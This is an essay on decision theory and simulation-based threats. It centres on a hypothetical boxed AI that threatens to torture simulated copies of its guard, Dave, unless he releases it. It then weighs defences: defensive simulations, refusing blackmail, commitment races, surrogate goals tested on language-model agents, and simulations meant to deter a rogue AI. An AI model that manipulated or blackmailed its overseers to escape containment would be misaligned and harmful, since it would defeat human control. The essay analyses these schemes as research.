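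Even a single case can be evidence. If someone has no idea what fraction of societies like ours build kind simulations, and treats every fraction as equally likely, she should at first expect half of them to do it. Seeing one society do it raises her estimate to two thirds, and seeing one decline lowers it to one third. But nobody has to start from such ignorance, and someone with a settled view of how civilisations behave would hardly change her estimate. The sceptic also objected that people want all sorts of things, including the end of the world and unlimited beer, and saw no reason to single out the wish for an electronic heaven. crmflynn singled it out because the wish could lead people to build such a heaven, whereas believing in a god does nothing to create one.

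A third participant gave a better basis for the link. If our descendants simulate our history, the people in those simulations are versions of us, and they will decide as we decide. No single copy can change whether it is simulated, but all of them together determine how many simulated copies there are. The sceptic objected that reconstructions made centuries later would be inaccurate, so the copies might decide differently from the originals. The reply was that they could choose different words and still agree on a major question, such as whether to support building simulations. Such copies are close to Lewis's imperfect replicas. But the argument applies only to a plan to simulate our own past. The people in crmflynn's kind simulations are not copies of us, so in their case the link depends on the looser resemblance.

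### Civilisations that simulate one another

If distant civilisations simulated us, they would be the missing predictor. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined this in his essay "The Hour I First Believed", published on 1 April 2018. He begins with two players in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect, and who each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can propose a deal to the simulated opponent and see whether it accepts, knowing that the real opponent is doing the same. Alexander then replaces the players with superintelligences in universes that can't affect one another. Each works out which others exist and what they want, and all of them agree to pursue an average of their values. They become in effect a single mind, whose aims Alexander identifies with the moral law.

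This mind could reward people in universes it can't reach. When someone died, it could run a thousand copies of that person and give them a pleasant continuation, much as Turchin's benevolent AI does for the cancer patient. People who foresaw this would have a reason to behave as the mind wished. The mind would know how they had behaved because it simulates their world.

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that such dealings are impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. On this argument, a perfect simulation of a universe has every quality of a real one and so is itself real. Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so an AI couldn't look inside its own perfect simulation, and without looking it couldn't trade. If it did look, what it saw would change its behaviour and therefore the course of its own universe.

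The first part of this argument is weak. Alexander assumes that an AI is separated from the distant universe it is modelling, but the model runs on the AI's own computers, where the AI can look at it. The worry about changing course is more serious. If one AI simulates a second that is simulating the first, the simulation has to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end.

Heinen argues that small errors in an imperfect simulation grow over time, and that an AI can't notice or correct them because it can't observe the other universe. Simple AIs would also fall behind when simulating more complex ones. To prevent this, all the AIs would have to agree on a limit to their own complexity, but they couldn't reach that agreement without the trade it was supposed to make possible. This is a good objection to Alexander's picture of universes that stay perfectly synchronized. It doesn't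 show that all such dealings are impossible, because a predictor that is right slightly more than half the time can be good enough when the prize is large. But the AIs would still have no way to check that their predictions are even that accurate.

The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, expects advanced civilisations to avoid the endless nesting by using proofs instead of simulations. He relies partly on Payor's Lemma, which has a six-line proof. The lemma shows that two civilisations will both cooperate if they are committed to doing so once they can prove the statement "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate".

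1. x → (□x → x), which holds for any x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from a provable statement is provable too.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the supposition about how they behave.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now a theorem.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Each civilisation has to know in enough detail how the other makes decisions to prove things about them, though neither has to run a copy of the other. Dave has no such knowledge of any distant superintelligence. Critch expects a whole society of such civilisations, with shared norms that people can work towards by ordinary moral reasoning, and he thinks it misleading to picture one human facing one powerful stranger.

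*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that these norms might not protect us, because they might cover only beings able to take part in the bargaining, just as people make agreements with one another and still eat animals. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that threats of this kind probably don't work between AIs and humans, but worried that this reassurance would no longer apply once people have built advanced AI.

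### Too many possible threateners

One version of Roko's argument involves no predictor and no bargain. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, describes a person deciding whether to create observers who face the same decision and who will suffer if they decide against it. If people who decided in favour have filled the universe with such observers, then almost everyone who ever considers the question is simulated and at risk of suffering.

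The post compares this hypothesis with the ordinary one, in which the only observers are about seven billion humans, of whom perhaps one in ten thousand has considered the question. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person who finds herself considering it has evidence that favours the crowded universe by a factor of 10,000. This factor multiplies her prior probability, so if she had given the crowded universe one chance in a billion, she should now give it about one in 100,000. The factor also depends on counting all observers in the reference class, and it disappears if the class includes only people who are considering the question. The evidence doesn't favour torturers in particular, because someone like Dave, running defensive simulations that reward people for refusing, would also fill the universe with worried observers.

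For every imaginable agent that punishes people for not helping it, there is another that punishes them for helping. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* reports an argument by the LessWrong user Interstice that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any possible AI, because so many compete for our obedience and each has a reason to punish people who obey its rivals. The post replies that AIs that can compete this way should also be able to cooperate. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us what they would want from us.

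A stronger reply is that the possibilities don't cancel out, because whatever AI comes to exist will probably have wanted to exist. But this gives people little guidance, because an action that makes one AI more likely makes others less likely. The objection holds as long as we can't tell which way the possibilities lean, even if they don't balance exactly.

Rival threateners don't help Dave against the AI in the box, because that AI is in the room with him and has told him what it wants. But they undermine any plan that relies on unknown simulators to reward good behaviour, because other unknown simulators might punish it. This is less of a problem for Dave's own plan, since he knows who is supposed to run the simulations and what the copies have to do to get their party.

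### Where a predictor is needed

Dave's commitment can change what the boxed AI does only if the AI predicts his answer before it acts and has something to gain from that answer. He must also commit before the AI makes its prediction, because a later commitment would not deter it.

Nobody has to predict anything if he only wants to improve his odds of being somewhere pleasant. His resemblance to the original can link his choice to the original's, provided he accepts evidential decision theory (EDT) or a policy-based theory.

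The defensive simulations will exist if the original, or somebody acting for him, eventually runs them. This doesn't require a predictor, a correlation or even a promise. If the original forgot about the AI for forty years and then ran a billion simulations of that morning on a whim, there would be just as many rewarded copies as if he had promised at the terminal to run them. The promise matters to Dave while he is reading the message because it is his main reason to expect that the simulations will ever run.

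## Would the promise be kept, and what would it cost?

Suppose Dave promises to run the simulations, refuses to let the AI out and switches it off. A tortured copy would find out at once, and a rewarded copy would hear the party guests come in. If neither happens and Dave drives home, he can conclude that he was the original. Decades later, when he has a superintelligence that does as he asks, running the simulations will take computing power he could use for something else. It cannot make him safer, because he was never in danger of torture.

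Yet the promise helped Dave at the terminal only if he would keep it once he was in this comfortable position. If he can tell in advance that he wouldn't, he should expect no rewarded copies to exist alongside the million tortured ones, and his chance of being tortured is back at 99.9999%.

### Paying when the danger has passed

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, payment also falls due after the benefit has been received. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he reaches the city, a follower of CDT sees nothing more to gain by paying. A follower of EDT already knows that he is safe, so being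 $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Neither would pay, and both can foresee this in the desert, so the driver catches them lying and leaves them to die. A follower of FDT would pay, so the driver takes him to the city.

The hitchhiker at least pays for something he received. Dave's position is closer to the problem Nesov (2009) posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT keep their money, while followers of UDT pay.

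The philosopher Gary Drescher, who devised a similar case, thinks that paying is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of reality, because then somebody really gets the reward. Nesov excludes this possibility. Dave's rewarded copies would also be real people, but they would exist only if he kept his promise. This gives him a reason to keep it that Omega's victim lacks.

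Even if Dave follows a policy-based theory, knowing that identical reasoners choose alike isn't enough to make him keep his promise. He and his copies make the same choice at the terminal, but their lives diverge when the party or the torture begins, so only Dave has to decide whether to pay for the simulations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a combination of an unusual notion of causation and *updatelessness*, which gives UDT its name. Dave needs updatelessness here, because if he chooses the best policy after learning that he is the original, that policy will be to keep his computers for himself.

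The earlier standpoint can matter even when nobody makes a prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. If she shows every low card, then hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide her low ones, even when she would rather show them. Dave, safe at home, is like Alice with a low card. How a man in his position acts determines what people at the terminal can reasonably believe.

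An updateless Dave asks which plan he would have chosen before the message came, and the answer depends on whom he cared about then. Suppose running the simulations lowers the original's welfare by k units and gives one unit to each of R copies. If he would have counted every copy's welfare as his own, he should run them whenever R is greater than k, which is almost certain when R is in the billions. If he would have been selfish in the narrow sense of caring only about the man who drives home, running them takes k units from that man and gives him nothing, so even a follower of UDT should not do it, and Dave could not believe his own promise to do it.

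*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because it can always imitate an agent that reacts to its observations, while the reverse is not true. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Most people have never considered what they would owe to simulated copies of themselves. Dave would have to guess, many years later, what he would have chosen, and he would have an obvious motive to guess in his own favour.

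### Ways to make payment more likely

Dave might try to become the kind of person who keeps such promises, but Drescher doubts this is enough. Unless cultivating a disposition removes the later choice, a person still needs a reason to act on it, and having cultivated it isn't one. Dave needs either a motive that will outlast the danger or a device that forces him to keep the promise.

Concern for the copies is the most natural motive for keeping the promise. If Dave wants them to exist and be happy, even a follower of CDT can approve of running the simulations, because doing so causes their happiness. But simulated people can be happy without starting at the terminal, so kindness alone would lead him to break the promise and do something better. He would also have to care about keeping his word.

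David Matolcsi makes a promise of this sort in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He pledges to run simulations of societies like ours if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, and to give planets to simulated AIs that spare their humans. Nate Soares had objected to plans like this, arguing that the survivors might prefer to spend everything on themselves, since one big universe might be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that the survivors don't all have to agree. A few committed people could use their own shares, and a billionth of humanity's future resources might be enough. This is a good answer for Dave too, because he needs only one person willing to provide the resources. But Matolcsi's motive is to save people in worlds where things go badly, and keeping Dave's promise would save nobody.

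Dave could instead build the promise into his superintelligence, so that it runs the simulations even if he later changes his mind. But it would then have to follow his old instruction over his new one, which is uncomfortable in a machine that people may need to correct. A bigger problem is that the superintelligence doesn't exist when Dave is at the terminal, and by the time he can instruct it, he has known for years that he is the original. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, CDT tells people to bind themselves for future problems of this kind, but not for those already under way. A follower of CDT would therefore leave the instruction out.

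A contract can be signed earlier. Nesov describes one under which a person loses $1,000 to a third party if Omega asks for the $100 and doesn't get it. It works because the penalty is larger than the payment and the person signs before the toss. Dave could sign something similar on his first day at the laboratory. But the penalty would have to exceed whatever the computing power is worth to him, and someone would have to be able to enforce it against a man who commands a superintelligence. Dave and the enforcer could also agree to cancel the contract and share the savings, and the people harmed by this would never exist to object. A foundation whose only purpose was to run the simulations might be more reliable.

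The law could also work against him. Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced civilisations come to see simulating their ancestors as wrong, because of the suffering involved, and enforce a ban. A court might then refuse to uphold a contract to frighten billions of people.

One change to the plan could give even a selfish follower of CDT a reason to keep the promise. In the original version, the party comes straight after the refusal, so Dave learns that he is the original when it doesn't come. Suppose instead that the untortured copies go home, live on as he does, and get their reward only when they give the order to run the simulations. Dave must then decide whether to give the order without knowing whether he is the original, who will pay for the simulations, or a copy, who will get the reward. If he expects the original to give the order, he is almost certainly a copy and should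 give it. If he expects the original not to, there are no such copies, and giving the order is pointless. Either expectation would be self-fulfilling, so a selfish man might keep the promise under this plan, but he might not. The change also means that every copy needs a convincing world to live in for decades.

### How much computing would it take?

Bostrom collects estimates that allow a rough comparison. Simulating a human mind might take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The engineer Eric Drexler has outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴². *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, estimates that the energy of a single star could also support about 10⁴² operations per second.

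The table uses the higher figure for a mind. In its scenario, the AI has threatened to torture three million copies for a thousand years each, which would take about 10³⁴ operations.

| Computer | Operations per second | Minds it could run at normal speed | Time needed to carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sugar cube | 10²¹ | 10,000 | about 300,000 years |
| A one-metre box packed with a million such cubes | 10²⁷ | 10 billion | about 110 days |
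| A planet-mass computer | 10⁴² | 10²⁵ | about a hundred-millionth of a second |
| Ten billion stars, a tenth of a galaxy with 100 billion | 10⁵² | 10³⁵ | about a billionth of a billionth of a second |

The reader who proposed the defence imagined a box built with the technology of the day, which would be far weaker than the one in the table.

Dave needs little computer time for his side of the contest. If torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, he needs to reward 30 billion copies. Giving each of them a thousand years of bliss would take about 10³⁸ operations, or a ten-thousandth of a second on the planet-mass computer. Even if torture were a billion times as bad as the reward is good, ten seconds would be enough. Against a small box, he therefore needs far less than a share of a galaxy, which makes his promise much easier to keep.

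These figures cover only the minds. Bostrom thinks their surroundings would add little, because simulators can fill in fine detail when somebody looks for it. Computers are an exception, since a simulation may have to represent them down to their logic elements. But Dave sees only the AI's text, which the superintelligence could replay from a record. The version with the delayed reward takes much more computation. Simulating eight billion people for forty years takes about 10³⁶ operations, and doing it separately for each of 30 billion copies would take the planet-mass computer about eight hours. The superintelligence could still do this, but it would put an enormous number of bystanders through forty years of ordinary troubles.

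A small computer could in principle be very powerful. Bostrom cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, 500 million times as many as the planet-mass design. Dave is therefore relying on a gap in technology as well as a difference in size. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's limit, but an AI that could redesign its own hardware might narrow the gap.

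### If the threatener can expand too

The AI might also put off the torture until it has escaped by some other route. Arbital estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Whichever side controls those stars first may well be able to keep the other out, so Dave has to compare two possible futures. Let h be the probability that machines willing to torture him win, and suppose the winner runs the same number of copies either way. Nearly everyone at a terminal is tortured if those machines win and rewarded if they lose, so Dave's chance of being tortured is about h. SSA and SIA give the same result here, because both futures contain the same number of people at terminals.

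If torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, refusing is a good bet for Dave only if h is below about one in 10,000. Promising more copies will not help if the hostile side can match him.

Turchin expects the great majority of dangerous AIs to kill people for their atoms rather than torture them. He thinks an AI that aimed to torture people would result from a very unlikely mistake, such as a plus sign changed to a minus in the description of a benevolent AI's goals. If so, h is much smaller than the chance that AI destroys humanity. This should reassure Dave only a little, because the AI he faces has already threatened to torture him.

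Turchin also warns that a war of copies could use up nearly everything in the observable universe, even if the defenders won, and that colonising it for that purpose could prevent alien civilisations from ever arising. He suggests that benevolent AIs might limit the resources they use to rescue past sufferers. A similar limit would be sensible for Dave's successors, but a threatener that knew about it and was willing to use more resources could outnumber their copies.

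### What the copies go through

A defensive copy is convincing only if it believes that an AI is about to torture it. If thirty billion copies each spent five minutes at the terminal, they would live through about 285,000 years of fear in total.

Most people would probably accept five frightening minutes in exchange for a thousand happy years. The superintelligence could also shorten the fear by starting each copy ten seconds before the moment of choice, with memories of the earlier minutes, since only that moment matters to the defence. That would cut the copies' total time in fear to about 9,500 years.

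*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), which proposes simulations that give strong agents a motive to protect weak ones, suggests going further. The simulators would skip any computation that involved suffering, guess the results and use actors to fill the gaps. This could spare the bystanders in the version with the delayed reward. The simulators would still have to run the last few seconds at the terminal, because Dave is experiencing them and so can't be a copy that never does.

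Rescue simulations raise a harder problem, because in Turchin's first procedure the copies shared the sufferer's agony. He came to accept that, under this procedure, even if no evil AI ever existed, the benevolent AI would create the evil AI's imaginary victims in order to save them.

The best answer available is Turchin's current proposal to start the copies a moment after the pain, though it depends on his theory of personal identity. The copies would still wake up remembering extreme pain, so Turchin adds a step to soften memories that might traumatise them. A commenter on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* objected that the scheme gives 999 people a reason to fear the future so that one sufferer can feel more hopeful, which leaves the 999 slightly worse off than if they had been happy from the start. Turchin advises against making an AI carry out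 the scheme until the AI is superintelligent, has proved its benevolence and can judge whether the idea is good.

Dave's plan also requires somebody to release a superintelligence, which seems at odds with his job of guarding one. His best answer is that it can be a different superintelligence, and that the promise has no deadline. If a copy in the distant future counts as much as a copy in the box, he can wait until people know how to build an AI they have good reason to trust. But a long wait gives his successors more time to forget the promise or change their minds. The boxed AI might offer to run the defensive simulations itself right away if he lets it out. He should refuse that offer too, because once it was free he would have no way to make it keep its word.

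## Is it better to refuse the threat than to outnumber it?

Dave could make it his policy never to give in, instead of relying on distant galaxies. Elga advised Dr. Evil to surrender, but Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on Armstrong's post that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. He was relying on deterrence, since the AI might already have finished the torture by the time he pressed the button.

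Yudkowsky's general rule was to ignore all blackmail but respond to offers that leave both sides better off. He thought this was obviously right, but admitted he was not sure how to derive it, because it relied on parts of UDT and his own timeless decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

Parfit described a similar policy in 1984. He imagined people who cannot hide their dispositions from one another. Among them, a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats even when doing so hurts him, could enslave everyone else. Parfit's remedy is to become a *threat-ignorer*. A threat-fulfiller can see that a threat against such a person would fail and that he would then have to carry it out and harm himself, so he doesn't make it.

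The policy protects only the people who have it. One reader pointed out that the AI could still simulate many people who resemble Yudkowsky in most ways but don't press the button. Yudkowsky would have little reason to think he was one of them, but he might still care what happened to them. Wei Dai saw a wider problem, which is that anyone with enough computing power can threaten an AI that cares about simulated people, while an AI that wants only to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness.

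### How well must the threatener predict?

Suppose a threatener predicts whether each person would yield, is right with probability a, and threatens only those it expects to yield. The victim loses H if the threatener carries out the threat, and L by yielding instead. Someone who always refuses is threatened, and loses H, only if the threatener misjudges them. Someone who always yields is threatened, and loses L, whenever the threatener is right about them.

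- always refuse: expected cost = (1 − a) × H
- always yield: expected cost = a × L

Refusing is the better policy when (1 − a) × H is less than a × L, or

a > H/(H + L).

If H is 100 and L is 20, refusing is better only if the threatener is right more than 83% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the average loss is 10 from refusing and 18 from yielding. At 80%, it is 20 from refusing and 16 from yielding.

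| Harm from the threat compared with the cost of yielding (H/L) | Refusing is better if accuracy is above |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 17% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 83% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

Dave's row in the table depends on whom he cares about. If he is selfish, and torture would be 10,000 times as bad for him as anything he would lose by releasing the AI, he should refuse only if the AI is almost never wrong about what he will do. An AI that can copy his mind exactly might be that accurate, because it can watch what a single copy does. If he cares about everyone, the harm the freed AI would do may be worse than the torture, in which case he should refuse even an AI that guesses at random.

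The model also assumes that the threatener is selective about whom it threatens, which a boxed AI with time to spare may not be. Let t be the chance that someone who yields receives a threat, and e the chance for someone who refuses. Refusing is better when e × H is less than t × L. With H at 100 and L at 20, refusing is better only if people who yield receive threats more than five times as often as people who refuse.

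Refusal works only if the AI predicts Dave's choices well and acts on its predictions. Defensive simulations don't depend on this, but they require enormous computing resources, while refusal requires none. When refusal works, it also prevents the copies from being tortured. When it fails to deter the AI, it does nothing to lower Dave's own risk of torture. Dave can adopt both defences, because the copies he commits to simulating are rewarded for refusing.

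### Who commits first?

A threatener can have a fixed policy too. Suppose the AI has already committed to threatening everyone and torturing anyone who refuses, regardless of what they have resolved to do. Dave's policy then gets him tortured if he is a copy, and the AI wastes its computing time. A commenter on Armstrong's post concluded that the advantage goes to whichever side makes its commitment known first.

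Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver's only sensible choice is to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

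Such a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, and clock time matters only when it affects that order. Each agent does best by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, which may be before it has thought carefully. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had no way to bind herself to the threat, but an AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code.

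Even commitments against bullying can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. The first objects to any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first AI can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If each demands the share its own standard gives it, they demand about 117 units in total, and each treats the other's demand as bullying.

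Yudkowsky replied that only agents who act foolishly get caught in these races. Suppose he and another player will share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6 and claims to have no choice, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by committing to it early. If the other player makes the demand anyway, both get nothing about one time in six.

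Another commenter objected that the other player could do the same, punishing anyone whose idea of a fair split differs from its own. Each side would then be using punishment to try to change the other's behaviour. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described some properties a solution should have but had not derived one. Much the same was true of his rule about blackmail in 2010.

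Someone who doesn't want to race might avoid checking whether their opponent has made a commitment. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Dai had asked why anyone would bother to verify one. Suppose the AI offers Dave a proof that it will carry out its threat. Dave would be better off if the AI could not bind itself, so he has a reason not to read the proof. Someone answered that the AI might already have committed to torturing people who refuse to inspect its code. Dai replied that anyone who believed this would inspect the code, but asked how they could have come to believe it rather than the opposite. A driver in Chicken can likewise avoid seeing the other's commitment by wearing a blindfold, so the other driver gains nothing by throwing away their steering wheel.

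An agent that avoids learning about a threat can't be pressured by it, but may still make a commitment that conflicts with another agent's. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw, and now thinks the method might only prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands were incompatible, but an opponent that knew this could exploit it by demanding more.

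Kokotajlo is still fairly hopeful. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. Advanced AIs might build similar institutions. This hope is reasonable for a society of AIs, but Dave is alone with his AI and has no such institution to protect him.

### When is a threat really an offer?

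Yudkowsky's rule works only if people can tell blackmail from trade. Under Parfit's test, "I shall do X unless you do Y" is a threat if doing X would be worse for both sides, and a warning if doing X would be worse only for the listener.

Suppose an AI creates a billion people, starts torturing them, and offers to stop if Dave gives it something in return. A reader of Armstrong's post argued that the right response depends on why the AI started. If it did so to extort him, Dave should refuse, because a policy of giving in would motivate such an AI. If it simply enjoys torture, it would have tortured them anyway, and its offer to stop is a trade that benefits both sides. Another reader agreed but pointed out that an AI might have exploited this distinction by changing itself a billion years ago to enjoy torture, so that its blackmail would later look like trade.

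One could also define a threat as any action that is worse for the other party than what the agent would have done if that party did not exist. But critics saw no reason in decision theory to treat this baseline as special. An offer to make 100 paperclips can also be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could. Armstrong's story avoids most of these difficulties because the AI has told Dave that it will torture only the copies that refuse, and it gives no sign of enjoying torture.

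Even when a threat is clear, the person making it may be mistaken. In one of Parfit's examples, two people share an island, and one threatens to explode a bomb unless the other works for him. The victim frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day, the bully forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses, and both of them die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to keep the coconut. A policy theorist would say that the victim had accepted a small risk of this outcome and that his policy was still good. In the accuracy model, the expected loss from such a mistake is (1 − a) × H, although the victim's actual loss when it happens is H.

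### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

A different kind of defence is meant to make these mistakes harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann (2017) named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She therefore gives herself a *surrogate goal*, an otherwise pointless aim that she cares about strongly enough to attract Bob's threats. She comes to dread the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

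The equivalent for Dave would be to dread meaningless arithmetic on the AI's computer as much as he dreads torture. Few people could manage that, and Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems that act on people's behalf.

A surrogate goal is also hard to get right. Bob has to believe that Alice really has the new goal, but once she has it she would rather hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Yudkowsky objected that she would also want to drop the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann answered that she could bind herself not to change her goals again, and that a follower of UDT would act as if she had the new goal whenever that was the best policy.

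The two threats should also cost Bob the same. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) works out what happens otherwise. Let T be the harm to Alice, C the cost to Bob of carrying out the threat, and α how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the payment R that maximises

(αT − R) × (αC + R),

which gives R = α(T − C)/2. If α is 1, T is 100 and C is 40, Alice pays 30. If the surrogate threat costs Bob only 20, she pays 40. She can avoid this by choosing a surrogate that is just as costly to threaten, but Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, warns that in most settings at least one side won't know how attractive each threat is.

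Surrogate goals have a clear advantage over refusal because a well-chosen one takes nothing away from threateners. Refusal deprives them of what they would have gained, so they may punish people for adopting it. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and only then considering tougher policies, so that any punishment for those policies targets the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried the idea on language models. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted each model to yield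 to both threats equally often.

Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best, and a three-step procedure did nearly as well:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If so, it rewrites this as the ordinary threat, in a fresh context.
3. It responds to the rewritten threat in another fresh context, with no mention of surrogate goals.

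The fresh contexts matter because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to yield. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn for other reasons. In these, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by no more than about 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The results are encouraging, but the models dated from 2023 and 2024 and could only yield or refuse. They also responded oddly to threats in early tests. Some were inclined never to yield, while others yielded to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

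### Agreeing to fight less destructively

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that makes them all better off no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely only on promises that others can later verify were kept, because it is hard to prove what one really wants. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can either announce its claim or send its navy.

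| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 for the navy, 0 for the other | 5 for the navy, 2 for the other |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

Under the agreement, the countries write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out a plan fixed in advance for that pair of choices. Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so each country has the same reasons as before to choose either option. Neither has to trust the other to be reasonable, and neither does worse in any outcome. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for war, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even chance of war or joint control.) The gains come partly from options that neither country would choose alone, such as claiming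 the whole seaway.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) lets the parties also burn money, pay one another or sell a stake in the result to an outsider. Suppose two drivers in Chicken would lose 9 each in a crash, and any other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They can promise never to crash, and to pay money as if they had. If both choose not to swerve, each pays 9, and the outsider receives that 18 plus the 6 that the drivers gain by not crashing. An outsider who expects each driver to choose not to swerve one time in six expects to receive 24/36, or about 0.67, and should be willing to pay up to that for the stake, with the drivers splitting the price.

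Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could argue about how to share the gains.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists further problems in its April 2026 research agenda. If parties expect an agreement to soften any conflict, they may demand more. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by strictly forbidding an AI to change its values. One proposal is a *renegotiation program*, which keeps an agent's original demands. If those demands lead to conflict, the program proposes a less destructive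 way to fight and follows it if the other side proposes the same.

If the boxed AI only wants its freedom, it should be willing to threaten Dave with arithmetic instead of torture, provided it is convinced that arithmetic would frighten him just as much. An AI that enjoys torture would have no reason to make that change.

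## Can the prospect of being simulated deter the one who makes the threat?

The boxed AI frightens Dave by making him doubt that he is outside a simulation. In 2007, three years before Armstrong described that threat, Rolf Nelson proposed making a dangerous AI doubt that it is outside one. He posted the idea on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and developed it on a blog.

Nelson's example allows only two futures. In 2040, people either build a superintelligence that shares their interests or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nobody can make the good future more likely. But people can publicly promise, in 2007, what they will do if they reach it:

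1. Around 2050, they will ask the friendly superintelligence to copy the rogue AI that would have existed in the other future, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. They will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If the copy goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation.
4. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and does the calculation harmlessly, they will let it finish.

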